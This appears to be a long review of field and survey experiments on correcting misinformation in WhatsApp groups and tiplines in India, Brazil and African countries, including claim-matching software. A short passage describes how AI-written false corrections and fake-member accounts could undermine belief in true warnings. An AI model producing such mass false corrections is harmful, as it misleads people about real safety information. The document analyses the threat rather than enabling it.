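Quoting scripture could suit people who find it hard to contradict an elder. A nephew who posts a verse about truth is citing something his uncle respects, much as some young people in Delhi cited official reports. But messages promoting false cures often appeal to scripture too, and the experiment did not test what happens when both sides quote it.

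### False corrections of true news

Researchers have repeatedly found that the wording and sourcing of a correction make little difference. Neither Badrinathan and Chauchard nor Altay and colleagues found much benefit from citing a fact-check, and the European researchers found no consistent benefit either. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) describes an experiment with 2,228 participants in which researchers corrected people who had said they would share a false story. It made little difference whether the correction was blunt or hedged, or the explanation simple or detailed. Altay and colleagues also cite an experiment in which corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects.

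This is encouraging for people with little data or schooling. A woman who can't open a fact-check on her phone may do nearly as much good by writing "I don't think that's true" as by posting the link. But participants in Altay and colleagues' experiment could see only the fact-check's headline and couldn't open the article, and a full explanation might have persuaded more of them.

Users can just as easily express doubt about a true message. Badrinathan and Chauchard warned in ThePrint that this could make true stories less credible, and that political actors in India often have reasons to "correct" accurate information. BOOM reported that the two researchers had recommended that WhatsApp add a button for expressing doubt. Chauchard told Mare, Leiden University's newspaper, that Facebook had funded the research. He also said that people might call true things false, "and then we're in even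 bigger trouble".

The European researchers tested this by also showing participants true news with comments from other users calling it false. Eight of the nine results were again significant, with drops in perceived accuracy of 0.07 to 0.17 points. The researchers found no evidence that comments affected true and false news differently. In Germany, some of the true posts displayed the name of the outlet that published the story, but false corrections still lowered belief in these posts by 0.10 points.

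Participants seem to have reacted to doubt whether or not it was justified. But in Altay and colleagues' experiment, correcting false posts had no significant effect on belief in the true posts shown alongside them. Honest corrections are therefore unlikely to make people distrust everything, and the danger comes from comments that target true messages.

If honest and false corrections change belief by the same amount, discernment improves only when people cast doubt on false messages more often than on true ones. Garimella and colleagues identified 275 posts containing misinformation in their donated chats and at most two corrections, a rate below 1%. At that rate, anyone who cast doubt on one true message in a hundred would reduce discernment more than the honest members improved it.

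AI makes this kind of interference easy. A language model can write thousands of short, casual replies saying that a flood warning is old or that a vaccination notice is a hoax. It doesn't need to invent a convincing source, because citing a source adds so little to the effect of a correction.

A large group where few members know each other is an easier target than a family chat, because an automated account could join it and reply directly. The account's claim that a warning was false would usually reach a family chat only if a relative believed it and passed it on, and it would then look like an honest correction.

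A single false correction may be enough to change what people believe. In the European experiments, several comments or more likes did not consistently make a correction more effective. In the UK, however, comments casting doubt on true news had no clear effect when they had few likes, but lowered belief in it by 0.17 points when they had between 100 and 200. AI accounts that fake agreement could therefore make some false corrections more persuasive.

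### From mock chats to family groups

In the mock chats and posts, participants read corrections aimed at somebody else, as most people in a group do. When one member of a group of 33 posts a rumour and another corrects it, 31 others may be reading. The person who posted the rumour has more to lose by admitting the mistake, and there is less reason to expect the correction to persuade her.

Studies of real users suggest that a correction often fails to persuade the person who shared the rumour. *Community‐Driven Fact‐Checking on WhatsApp*, an analysis of public and private group chats, found that people often ignored corrections or took offence at being corrected in front of the group. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) based the conclusion in its title on tracking thousands of social media accounts. The main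 benefit of correcting a relative in a family group may therefore be that other members stop believing the rumour, even if the relative goes on posting other rumours.

None of the mock corrections came from a participant's own relative, who might be more persuasive. *Angry but Accurate* (2026), a paper about corrections on Twitter, cites earlier research in which people were far more likely to accept a correction from someone they had social ties with than from a stranger. In survey experiments for *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries*, people in India, Nigeria and Pakistan were more likely to pass on a correction from a relative or close friend than one from an acquaintance, but only about half of the participants in each country passed the attention checks.

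Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022) found in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* that voice messages corrected beliefs better than text or images did. A voice note from a daughter could therefore do more than a stranger's typed comment in a mock chat, but many young people are reluctant to correct their relatives at all.

The experiments also measured belief soon after participants read the correction, so they can't show whether its effect lasts. A rumour may come back a week later in another group, when people half remember the claim and have forgotten who denied it. If the effect wore off within days, relatives would have to keep repeating the correction.

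The experiments also don't show whether people would actually share less misinformation. Participants only said how likely they would be to share a post, and Altay and colleagues note that most social media users rarely share news. A small drop in the average rating could mean that a few frequent forwarders had stopped, which would do much to slow a rumour. It could also mean that many people who never forward anything had become slightly less interested, which would have little effect.

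Changing people's beliefs can change at least some related attitudes. Badrinathan, Chauchard and Niloufer Siddiqui studied rumours that encourage attacks on religious and ethnic minorities in India and Pakistan. Political Science Now, a political science news site, reports that correcting these rumours reduced both belief in them and support for vigilante violence. This does not establish whether people who tell a researcher they oppose such violence would also speak up as a mob was forming.

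The participants were also better educated than many of the people who depend on social verification. In Altay and colleagues' Indian and Brazilian samples, the typical participant had about two years of education after high school. Chauchard and Badrinathan describe India's online population, which their sample represents, as skewed towards educated, wealthy, upper-caste men. Education did not significantly affect whether Altay and colleagues' participants believed the false posts, but a survey with few poorly educated people is a weak test of whether education matters.

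The evidence from African countries is thinner still. Altay and colleagues cite experiments in Nigeria and South Africa in which corrections by professional fact-checkers reduced false beliefs. Those experiments did not test corrections from neighbours or fellow church members.

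## Field experiments: lessons, regular fact-checks and less WhatsApp

Unlike the experiments with mock chats, field experiments can show whether an effect lasts for weeks or months. In the Indian state of Bihar, one team also questioned the parents of the children it had taught.

### A course for teenagers in Bihar

*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. Only 19% of the pupils used the internet, and 11.5% had their own phone. Jeevika, a state government agency, promoted the trial as an official course with a certificate, and pupils signed up without knowing which subject they would study. The researchers then randomly assigned about half of the villages to lessons on misinformation and the rest to lessons in conversational English.

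The English lessons make the comparison fairer because both groups spent the same number of afternoons in the same kind of classroom. But DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, chose 50 of 400 applicants to teach the misinformation course, while a local consultant recruited the English teachers. Better teaching could therefore explain part of the result.

Both courses ran in community libraries from November 2023 to March 2024 and had four 90-minute sessions. In the misinformation course, the first session explained what misinformation is and what harm it does. The second covered biases, such as people's tendency to believe what confirms their views. In the third, pupils learned to judge sources and verify claims. The fourth was about vaccines and about talking to relatives. In one exercise, one pupil played a parent who had shared something false at a family dinner, and another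 played the child who had to respond.

The lessons used health examples. Teachers taught pupils to notice emotional language and to ask who would know the answer. For a medical question, that might be the government's community health worker. Teachers didn't tell pupils which newspapers or channels to trust, partly because most information in the villages comes from friends and family.

Pupils attended three of the four sessions on average, and 53% attended all four. The results include every pupil in the chosen villages, even those who missed classes, so they probably understate the course's effect on those who attended.

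In the weeks after the last session, interviewers asked 12,008 of the pupils at home to rate eight health statements, four of them false. Discernment was 0.32 SD higher among pupils in the misinformation villages. The researchers estimate that the course moved the median pupil from the 50th to the 61st percentile of the comparison group. Only two of the eight statements had come up in class, and the result held when those two were excluded. The effect was largest for the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19 (0.44 SD) and smallest for the claim that mobile phone towers cause cancer (0.18 SD).

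Pupils also became better at deciding which stories to share and which sources to trust, by 0.21 SD in each case. They said they would rely less on alternative medicine for serious illnesses. But they were no better than the English pupils at defining the biases they had studied.

At first, the course also made pupils slightly more sceptical of true statements. Amar and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off, since the pupils tended to believe nearly everything and Indian news channels sometimes broadcast fabricated stories. The researchers could no longer detect this effect when they phoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils about four months after the course.

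In these phone interviews, discernment on health was still 0.26 SD higher. The interviewers also asked about political stories that had gone viral during India's 2024 general election, a subject the lessons had deliberately avoided, and discernment on these was 0.31 SD higher. The pupils seem to have learned a way of judging claims that they could apply to a new subject.

### From children to parents

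The interviewers also spoke to one parent or guardian of each pupil they phoned. The parents of pupils who had taken the misinformation course were 0.27 SD better at telling true health claims from false ones, about the same as the pupils' own advantage at the time.

The Bihar study gives the best causal evidence so far that checking skills can spread within a family. The young people in Delhi described correcting their relatives, but nobody tested what the relatives believed afterwards. In the mock chats, researchers measured belief, but the corrections came from strangers. In Bihar, the researchers chose the villages at random, the parents did not attend the lessons, and the parents answered the questions themselves. The difference in their answers must come from the course or, though this is very unlikely, from chance. Their children most likely passed on what they had learned, even though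 deference stops many young Indians from contradicting their elders.

The trial doesn't show how the learning reached the parents. Pupils took home a summary sheet after each session, and some homework involved discussing the subject with their families, so parents could have learned from the sheet or from their children. The typical mother in the study had no more than five years of schooling, so some parents may have needed a child to read the sheet to them. Parents could also have heard about the lessons from their neighbours' children, because pupils from the same village took the same course. To separate these routes, researchers could give some families the handouts without the lessons and others the lessons without the handouts.

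The result for parents also comes from a much smaller sample than the main result. About 1,800 parents, all interviewed by phone, answered enough questions to get a score. The effect was robust only for health claims, whereas the pupils had improved on political claims too.

Amar and colleagues measured what parents believed, not what anyone said at home or wrote in a family group, so their results don't show whether family members corrected each other. A mother could have learned that papaya leaves don't cure dengue even if her son never corrected a message.

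The pupils' own answers suggest that speaking up is harder to teach. After the course, they were less willing to share a friend's false story but no more willing to tell the friend it was false, even though they had practised a similar conversation in class. The researchers also let pupils enter a lottery for either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and volunteer as "truth ambassadors", who would help the local government dispel rumours in a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices, but most pupils in both groups gave the most favourable answers, which left little room for improvement.

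Boys did become more active, both in what they said they would do and in these two choices. Girls' discernment improved as much as boys', but they did not become more active. Amar and colleagues point to norms that discourage girls from confronting people or taking on public roles. In families where these norms are strong, a daughter may recognise a false message as reliably as her brother but leave it to him to object.

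### One hour of training in 2019

*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested a much shorter lesson in an experiment with 1,224 people in India during the 2019 elections. Some of them received an hour of in-person training on corrections, ways to resist false stories and the importance of verifying them. On average, the training did not significantly improve their ability to identify misinformation.

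Supporters of the ruling party got worse at spotting false stories that suited their side. Badrinathan interprets this as motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. A lesson in scepticism might have given them better arguments for rejecting claims they already disliked, but the average result doesn't show how they reasoned.

The two trials differ in more than length, so they don't establish that six hours of teaching work and one hour doesn't. The Bihar pupils were teenagers who learned alongside their classmates over several months, with the government's backing and without any mention of politics. The 2019 participants had a single session in the middle of an election campaign. Amar and colleagues also did not vary the number of sessions. Benefits appeared only among pupils who attended at least two sessions, or three for most outcomes, but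 the pupils who kept coming may have been the keenest.

The later trial found no sign that party loyalty changed the effect of the lessons, but it measured party loyalty only indirectly. Because the researchers were working with the government, they could not ask pupils' families which party they supported. Instead, they asked local leaders how each caste group in the village tended to vote and estimated every household's party from the answers. Such a rough measure could easily miss a backlash like the one in 2019.

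### Fact-checks by WhatsApp in South Africa and Zimbabwe

Fact-checkers can reach more people by phone than in a classroom. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation based in South Africa. They recruited 8,947 adults through Facebook advertisements. Every two weeks for six months, Africa Check sent most of them three fact-checks by WhatsApp, usually about false claims then circulating in South Africa. A comparison group received none.

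The researchers tried four formats. Some people got a one-sentence summary of each fact-check with a link to the full article. Others got a podcast in which two hosts explained how they had checked the claims. The podcast came in a long version, a short version and an "empathetic" version, in which the hosts also acknowledged that fear and concern for loved ones can lead people to believe false stories.

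The researchers also paid participants to take monthly quizzes, and paid more to those who got most answers right. For 83% of the people receiving fact-checks, the quizzes were about the fact-checks. Everyone else answered questions about popular culture.

After six months, people quizzed on the fact-checks were 0.06 SD better than the comparison group at judging news stories that Africa Check had not covered, and 0.11 SD more sceptical of well-known conspiracy theories. The first effect would put the average participant above about 52% of the comparison group. People who received the fact-checks but were quizzed on popular culture showed little improvement in judging news stories.

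The average hides large differences between formats. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, gives the separate results:

| Format | Gain in discernment | Gain in scepticism of conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence texts | 0.12 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Podcast, 4–6 minutes | Not significant | Not significant |
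| Podcast, 6–8 minutes | Not significant | 0.11 SD |
| Empathetic podcast | 0.14 SD | 0.17 SD |

In an interview for EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight*, the researchers suggested that the texts suited people with little time, and that people who liked podcasts kept listening only if the hosts sounded sympathetic. Participants opened only about 11% of the links in the texts, but they could learn that a claim was false from the message itself, which was also an advantage for people who run short of data.

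Participants didn't verify claims more often overall, but they consulted Africa Check more and traditional media less. People who received the texts or the empathetic podcast said they shared less of what they saw on social media, by about 0.11 SD. The texts also made people more willing to follow COVID-19 rules such as wearing a mask.

The fact-checks taught people, among other things, that simply asking others is not an effective way to verify a claim. This lesson could protect someone whose cousin is repeating the same rumour, but it could also make her less likely to listen when the cousin is right.

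The trial probably made the fact-checks look more useful than they would be for the average South African. Participants were 28 years old on average, and three-quarters lived in urban areas. Only 4,543 people reached the final survey, and they had taken 88% of the monthly quizzes, which suggests they were unusually committed. Participants were also given money for their attention, unlike most subscribers to a fact-checking service. But as the payments were ending, people who had received fact-check quizzes were more likely than the comparison group to sign up for Africa Check's podcast, so some of them had come to want it.

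An earlier study in Zimbabwe found larger effects on a narrower subject. *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) tested messages about COVID-19 that a trusted civil society organisation sent to 27,000 subscribers to its WhatsApp newsletter. The researchers randomised when subscribers received the messages, to compare those who had already seen them with those who had not. Among 864 people surveyed, the messages raised knowledge about COVID-19 by 0.26 SD.

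The researchers also measured whether people were breaking lockdown rules, which few would readily admit. They used a list experiment, in which people say how many activities on a list apply to them but not which ones. For some people, the list also included breaking lockdown. If their average count were 0.4 higher than the others', about 40% of them would be breaking lockdown. By this measure, the messages reduced lockdown-breaking by 30 percentage points.

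A drop of that size is striking for a few WhatsApp messages, but list experiments give imprecise estimates, and one with several hundred people could be far from the true figure. The subscribers had also chosen to hear from this organisation before the pandemic. Someone who gets the same message from an unknown number has less reason to believe it. The survey questions also covered the subject of the messages, while the South African researchers set a harder test, using claims Africa Check had never mentioned.

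### Reminders about accuracy in Kenya and Nigeria

Teaching people to recognise falsehoods won't help if they share posts without considering whether the posts are true. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, tested ways to make people think before sharing. They recruited 7,498 people in Kenya and 7,794 in Nigeria through Facebook. An automated account on Facebook Messenger showed participants true and false posts about preventing and treating COVID-19, and asked whether they would share each one publicly or in a private message. Nobody shared anything during the study, so it was a survey experiment, though in a realistic setting.

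The researchers first tried 40 combinations of warnings, tips, videos and reminders on 4,761 people. As results came in, an algorithm assigned more people to whatever had worked best for earlier participants like them. The researchers then tested the most promising methods on another 10,531 people.

Without any intervention, people said they would share 47% of the false posts and 68% of the true ones. A reminder to consider accuracy lowered the figure for false posts by 2.3 percentage points and had no detectable effect on true posts. Facebook's tips for spotting false news had a similar effect, but it could have been due to chance.

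Labels saying that fact-checkers had rated a post false made no detectable difference to sharing, nor did links to related articles. WhatsApp couldn't add such labels to encrypted messages, but it could show a general reminder without weakening encryption, because the reminder doesn't depend on what a message says. The evidence for the reminder was weaker, though, for decisions to share a post privately, where the drop of 1.8 points could be due to chance.

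The best method also depended on the person. Offer-Westort and colleagues used the first round of results to predict who would benefit more from the tips than from the reminder. About a fifth of participants did, and they tended to be older and less used to digital technology. In this group, people who saw the tips said they would share 49% of false posts, while those who saw the reminder said they would share 56%. A reminder to think about accuracy may not help someone much if they don't know how to spot a false post. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs another test before anyone relies on it.

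### Using WhatsApp less before an election

Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers tried to keep rumours from reaching people. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, studied more than 700 WhatsApp users. People needed the app for work and family, so instead of asking them to give it up, the researchers asked some of them to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, videos and voice notes for three weeks and not to open any they received. Text messages still arrived. According to Ventura and Tucker's presentation *Deactivation Experiments* (2025), participants were paid for this.

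A few days after the election, the researchers showed participants four true and four false news headlines. People who had avoided media remembered seeing fewer of the false rumours (by 0.38 SD). They also remembered seeing less of the true news, though the drop was smaller. But they were no better at judging which headlines were true, and their feelings about political opponents had not changed.

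The way the researchers measured belief may partly explain this result. Someone who missed a rumour in October can still find it plausible when a survey shows it to her in November, especially if it flatters her candidate. Without the survey, she might never have seen it. The trial therefore shows that three weeks with fewer rumours didn't improve people's judgement, but the rumours they missed could still have done harm.

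The average also combined opposite changes in two groups. People who usually received political content on WhatsApp several times a day got better at identifying false rumours, while people who rarely received any got worse. These subgroup results are uncertain because the study had about 700 participants.

*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports similar results from a larger trial. Researchers paid people in Brazil, India and South Africa to change how they used WhatsApp for four weeks before elections in 2024. Some avoided media on the app, as in the first trial, and others limited themselves to ten minutes a day. Ventura and Tucker put the final sample at 2,220 people. Participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but they kept up less with political news. They got no better at judging what was true, and their political attitudes stayed the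 same. They felt better, particularly if they spent the extra time offline.

These trials provide little evidence about correction by peers or family. The researchers measured effects on the participants, not on the relatives in their groups. A person who stops opening videos can't pass on the false ones, but she also can't object to one her uncle has posted.

### Joining party groups and news channels

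Adding people to WhatsApp groups can improve their knowledge. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, recruited 3,056 WhatsApp users around Chennai in the month before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu. Participants saw an invitation to a group run by one of the two main parties. Of those who clicked on it, some joined the party's real group, some joined a copy that showed only messages from party officials, and others joined no group.

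About four weeks later, people in the real groups were 0.17 standard deviations better at telling true political news from false, mostly because they had become more confident in true headlines about the party whose group they had joined. Their belief in rumours and invented stories hardly changed. The groups seem to have spread news more than they corrected falsehoods.

The groups also moved people who had started out in the political middle towards the group's party, by 0.20 SD. Neither effect was significant among people who saw only the officials' messages. In the real groups, officials wrote about seven of the 113 posts on an average day, and people there paid more attention to what they received. Carney concludes that the groups' influence comes from the exchange between ordinary members, even though most were strangers to each other.

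This complicates the case for relying on peers, because the members who kept newcomers informed probably also won some of them over to the party. Someone running AI accounts in such a group would do better to present them as ordinary members than as party officials, though Carney's trial included no AI accounts.

Professional news sent without conversation had less effect in Brazil. In an experiment in November and December 2024, Mont'Alverne, Rossini and Kalogeropoulos (2026, *Do WhatsApp news channels help users navigate the information environment*) asked 601 people to subscribe to either a regional news channel or a fact-checking channel on WhatsApp, both run by Globo, Latin America's largest media group. The experiment did not change belief in misinformation or trust in the media, but participants felt less tired of news and engaged with it more on WhatsApp.

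The trial could have missed a small benefit. In a simple comparison of two equal groups totaling 601 people, an effect would have needed to be about 0.16 SD to be statistically significant. The average gain in discernment in South Africa was well under half of that, and it took six months and paid quizzes.

### Dose, cost and duration

The longest programmes had some of the clearest effects, but time spent does not explain all the differences. In South Africa, the long podcasts produced no significant gain in discernment, although hearing them all meant listening for about an hour and a half over six months. The texts, which contained about 39 sentences in total, did improve it. Repetition may matter more than length, provided that people pay attention. The pupils in Bihar had a teacher and classmates to keep them involved, and many South Africans had a paid quiz.

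Amar and colleagues put the full cost of their course at about $4.84 per pupil, or a little over $110 for an average village in the trial. They estimate it could cost less than $1 per pupil with existing schoolteachers and no start-up expenses. But they hired outside teachers because Bihar's own are often overworked or absent, so nobody has tested the cheaper version. In an earlier survey of public schools in Bihar, only half of the enrolled pupils were present on the days of the visits.

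Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (*How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation*, 2024) recommend light-touch programmes just before elections and other events that attract misinformation, because these are cheaper to expand. A reminder that costs almost nothing could prevent more sharing of misinformation across a whole country than a good course in a few hundred villages. However, the failed training of 2019 took place during an election, when party loyalties are strong. The reminder in Kenya and Nigeria worked on claims about COVID-19, and it might work less well on stories that help a candidate the reader supports.

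A government could use both approaches at different times. It could run a course months before an election, since the gains in Bihar lasted at least four months and extended to political stories, then send reminders just before the vote, when people are about to share something. Regular fact-checks would help with new rumours in between, but it is less clear how long their effects last once the fact-checks stop. Bowles et al. (2022), in *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, registered a plan to survey the South African participants again about nine months after the last message.

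None of these trials specifically tested AI-made persuasion, and some of what they taught may not work against it. For example, the Bihar pupils learned about reverse image search, which doesn't help with a generated picture. They also learned to ask a health worker about a medical claim, which works just as well whether a person or AI wrote the message.

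## Tipline records: what people send in and what they get back

In the South African trial, Africa Check chose which rumours to cover every two weeks, whereas tipline users choose by forwarding messages they doubt. Fact-checkers keep these messages, and researchers have used them to study what people ask about, which languages they use and, in one case, how long they wait for an answer.

Much of this research comes from Meedan, a non-profit whose software runs many tiplines. Scott Hale, Meedan's director of research, co-wrote all four academic papers discussed below. Two state that the authors alone chose the questions and methods, but Meedan still has an interest in showing that tiplines work.

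### From a forwarded message to an answer

Suppose a woman in Lucknow gets a message saying that steam kills the coronavirus. She adds a tipline's number to her phone and forwards the message to it. An automated reply may offer her a menu. Software then compares her message with those fact-checkers have already dealt with and, if it finds a close match, immediately sends her the existing answer. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) shows a demonstration tipline doing this with a question about alkaline foods and COVID-19.

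If the match is weaker, a fact-checker confirms or rejects it. A message with no match waits in a queue until a fact-checker has time to read it and decide whether it contains a claim that evidence could settle. Many messages are opinions, greetings or spam. If the message does contain such a claim, the fact-checker researches it and publishes a fact-check, which the tipline sends to the people who asked.

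Fact-checkers turned to software because they could not keep up by hand. Comprova, a project run by 24 Brazilian newsrooms, received more than 105,000 submissions in the months before the 2018 presidential election. Claire Wardle, who helped oversee it, told BuzzFeed News that the work was overwhelming (*WhatsApp's New Tip Line Is Apparently "Not A Helpline" For Fake News*). Many people sent in the same genuine photo of a ballot box in the back of a truck, often with a caption wrongly suggesting fraud against Jair Bolsonaro, and the team had to answer each person separately.

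From October 2019, Meedan's software took over much of this repetitive work for AFP, Africa Check, BOOM and India Today. Meedan's *Insights from 5,700 fact-checks on the WhatsApp Business API* reports that these organisations received more than 180,000 submissions from India, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, and produced nearly 5,700 fact-checks, or about one for every 32 submissions. One fact-check can answer hundreds of copies of a rumour, so these totals don't show how many people got an answer. The project operated in four languages, far fewer than people speak in those five countries.

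Old fact-checks stay useful because rumours recur. During India's second wave of COVID-19 in 2021, Meedan found that home remedies fact-checkers had debunked a year earlier were again among the most common requests on six Indian tiplines. Messages praising President Bolsonaro dominated two Brazilian tiplines. Many expressed opinions or appealed to emotion, so fact-checkers had nothing to check.

### How software recognises a claim

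*Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021) describes the system behind Meedan's tiplines. A language model turns each message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow. The arrows of messages with similar meanings point in similar directions, even if the messages share few words. The software calculates the cosine similarity of two messages, which is 1 if their arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It automatically groups messages that score above 0.95 and suggests less similar matches to a fact-checker.

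For example, one message in the researchers' data warned that "a barber's napkin touches 5 noses minimum". Another said that barbers rub a towel on the noses of at least four or five people. Human judges considered these the same claim, so one fact-check could answer both. Claims with similar wording can still need different fact-checks. A headline about a fake picture of Narendra Modi may differ by only a name from one about a fake picture of the cricketer Virat Kohli.

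The researchers wanted the system to work in Indian languages that lacked good embeddings. They started with a model that worked well in English and trained a second model to reproduce its embeddings. For each English sentence and its translation into a language such as Tamil, they adjusted the second model until its embeddings of both sentences were close to the first model's embedding of the English one. This requires a large collection of translated sentences, which is harder to find for a low-resource language.

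They then compared the software's matches with the judgements of native speakers. Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches that the software finds. If both shares are 80%, the F1 score is 0.80. The best score in each language, and the similarity cut-off that produced it, were as follows:

| Language | F1 score | Best cut-off |
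|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Malayalam | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Tamil | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The Tamil score is uncertain because it depends on only about 33 matching pairs, but two existing multilingual models scored even lower on the same data (0.50 and 0.26).

Kazemi and colleagues examined 89 of the software's mistakes and found that 65 were missed matches. A missed match takes up a fact-checker's time, while a false match may send someone the answer to a different question, so it makes sense to require a high similarity score for automatic replies. But an English message with a score of 0.85 is probably a version of a known claim and still has to wait for a person. AI rewordings of a known rumour could be delayed in the same way.

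### Languages, spelling and sound

The researchers did not test Portuguese or any African language. Newer models probably cover more languages, but a tipline in Hausa or Zulu would need its own test before fact-checkers could trust it to reply automatically. In a survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 36.5% of organisations named poor support for non-English languages as a difficulty in using AI tools.

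People also write the same language in different ways. Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters, which causes errors in software trained on standard text. Shahi and Hale used Google Translate on one such question, which asked whether Maharashtra was in lockdown, and got "Is Maharashtra Lokhadun?" In Brazil, differences in capitalization, punctuation and accents interfered with matching until researchers removed them.

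Long messages are also a problem because a single fact-check can't easily deal with many claims. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular WhatsApp message that listed 60 supposed achievements of President Bolsonaro, with varying accuracy. When the researchers looked for tweets resembling a message with false poll results, the closest matches expressed support for Bolsonaro but didn't mention polls, because the software had matched the message's political tone instead of its claim.

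Software can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, for a picture that changes only slightly when someone saves the picture in another format or makes a small edit. This works well for a picture that people forward repeatedly, whether or not AI made it. But if someone generates a new picture of the same invented scene for every group, each picture has a different fingerprint.

Hale and colleagues compared videos using only the images, not the sound. A tipline using this method could confuse a genuine speech with a copy in which somebody had replaced the politician's voice. If fact-checkers had already confirmed that the original was genuine, the tipline might then send that verdict to a user who had submitted the fake.

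### Checkpoint, the 2019 tipline that was "not a helpline"

In April 2019, just over a week before voting began in India's general election, WhatsApp announced Checkpoint, a tipline run by the Indian company Proto. BuzzFeed News sent it two links, three texts and three images about Indian politics, and more than 24 hours later had received no verdict on any of them. When the reporters asked why, Proto published a page explaining that the tipline was "not a helpline" and was meant mainly to collect data for research. A WhatsApp spokesperson said the company had not meant to suggest that everyone would get an answer.

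The data did turn out to be useful for research. In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) analysed the 157,995 messages that Checkpoint received in four months and compared them with posts from more than 5,000 political WhatsApp groups that anyone with a link could join.

The tipline had received 67% of the images and 23% of the texts that people shared more than 100 times in the public groups. Among the most-shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, perhaps because they were already circulating in private chats. By contrast, only 12 of 119 popular texts from the groups matched anything in the published fact-checks and related tweets that the researchers had collected, so fact-checkers who watched only public social media would have missed most of what was popular on WhatsApp.

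For items that appeared both on the tipline and in the public groups, about 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after the item was first sent to the tipline. Even an instant answer from fact-checkers, seen by everyone in the groups, would have come too late for about 61% of the image shares.

The most common election claim the researchers found in the text messages was false advice for voters whose names were missing from the electoral roll. People sent it in 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages. With good claim matching, one fact-check could have answered all of them. But Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues had no record of the answers Checkpoint sent, so their study shows how well a tipline can detect popular messages but not how well this one helped its users. Many users expected help, and some wrote again to ask what had happened to their request.

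### Three days for an answer

Shahi and Hale had access to the fact-checkers' answers as well as the questions. They studied tiplines run by members of Ekta, a group of six Indian fact-checking organisations, between March and May 2021, when five regions held elections during the second wave of COVID-19. They sampled 580 text messages (271 in English, 199 in Hindi and 110 in Telugu) from 451 people.

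Fact-checkers gave no verdict on 384 of these messages, or about 66%. They marked the messages as inconclusive or out of scope, or asked the sender for more information. Some people had misunderstood what a tipline does, like the person who asked "what is the capital of India". Others seemed to want a different kind of help, including one who wrote in Hindi, "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious".

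Of the 196 messages that got a verdict, fact-checkers rated 105 false, 33 partly false and 58 (nearly a third) true. Confirming true messages is useful during an epidemic, when someone may need to know whether a lockdown notice is genuine, and it gives people less reason to distrust everything.

Fact-checkers published an answer an average of 2.92 days after someone first sent in a claim. The average was 2.15 days for English claims and 3.2 for Telugu ones. About 94% of claims had an answer within four days, though a few took weeks. The sample included only messages that fact-checkers had processed, so Shahi and Hale could not measure how many people never heard back.

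Three days is a long time for a popular rumour. On Checkpoint in 2019, half the submissions of a typical popular claim arrived within about five hours of each other. If the same was true in 2021, most people who asked about a new popular claim asked before the tipline had an answer. It could still reply later, but by then they might have forwarded the message or forgotten about it. People who asked about an old claim could get an answer from the software at once.

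No one in the study sent claims to more than one organisation, and 392 of the 451 people wrote only once. A person could still be waiting for an answer from one organisation when another had already checked the rumour. Shahi and Hale suggest that fact-checkers should pass requests on to each other, particularly when one of them doesn't work in the user's language.

### Brazil's election bot

Before Brazil's 2022 election, voters could send questions through a WhatsApp chatbot run by the country's electoral court, the TSE. WhatsApp promoted the bot heavily, and millions of people used it for information about voting. Hale and colleagues compared its fact-checking feature with three tiplines run by fact-checkers, from the start of September to mid-November:

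| | Fact-checkers' tiplines | Electoral court's bot |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 49,422 | 223,621 |
| Most common type | Video | Text (83%) |
| Average length of text | 637 characters | 35 characters |

People forwarded long messages to the fact-checkers, but they mostly used the bot like a search engine, typing phrases such as "ballot fraud" or "place of voting" and often just a candidate's name. The most common entry was "ballot security", which the bot had given as an example. Someone who types "ballot fraud" may be worried about a particular rumour, but the fact-checker can't tell which one. Until 21 September the bot accepted only text, so nobody could send it a suspicious video.

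Few items reached both services. Of the videos sent to either one, 18% appeared on both, compared with 1% of images and almost no texts. The researchers also found that when the number of tipline users doubled, the number of different texts about doubled too. New users therefore brought new rumours for fact-checkers to examine, rather than mainly duplicates that software could answer.

A few rumours produced many duplicates. The fact-checkers received 210 copies of a video claiming that votes would not count if people pressed the confirm button too quickly. They also received 114 copies of a message listing cities where "dead people voted for Lula". The first copy of that message arrived less than an hour before the earliest matching tweet the researchers found.

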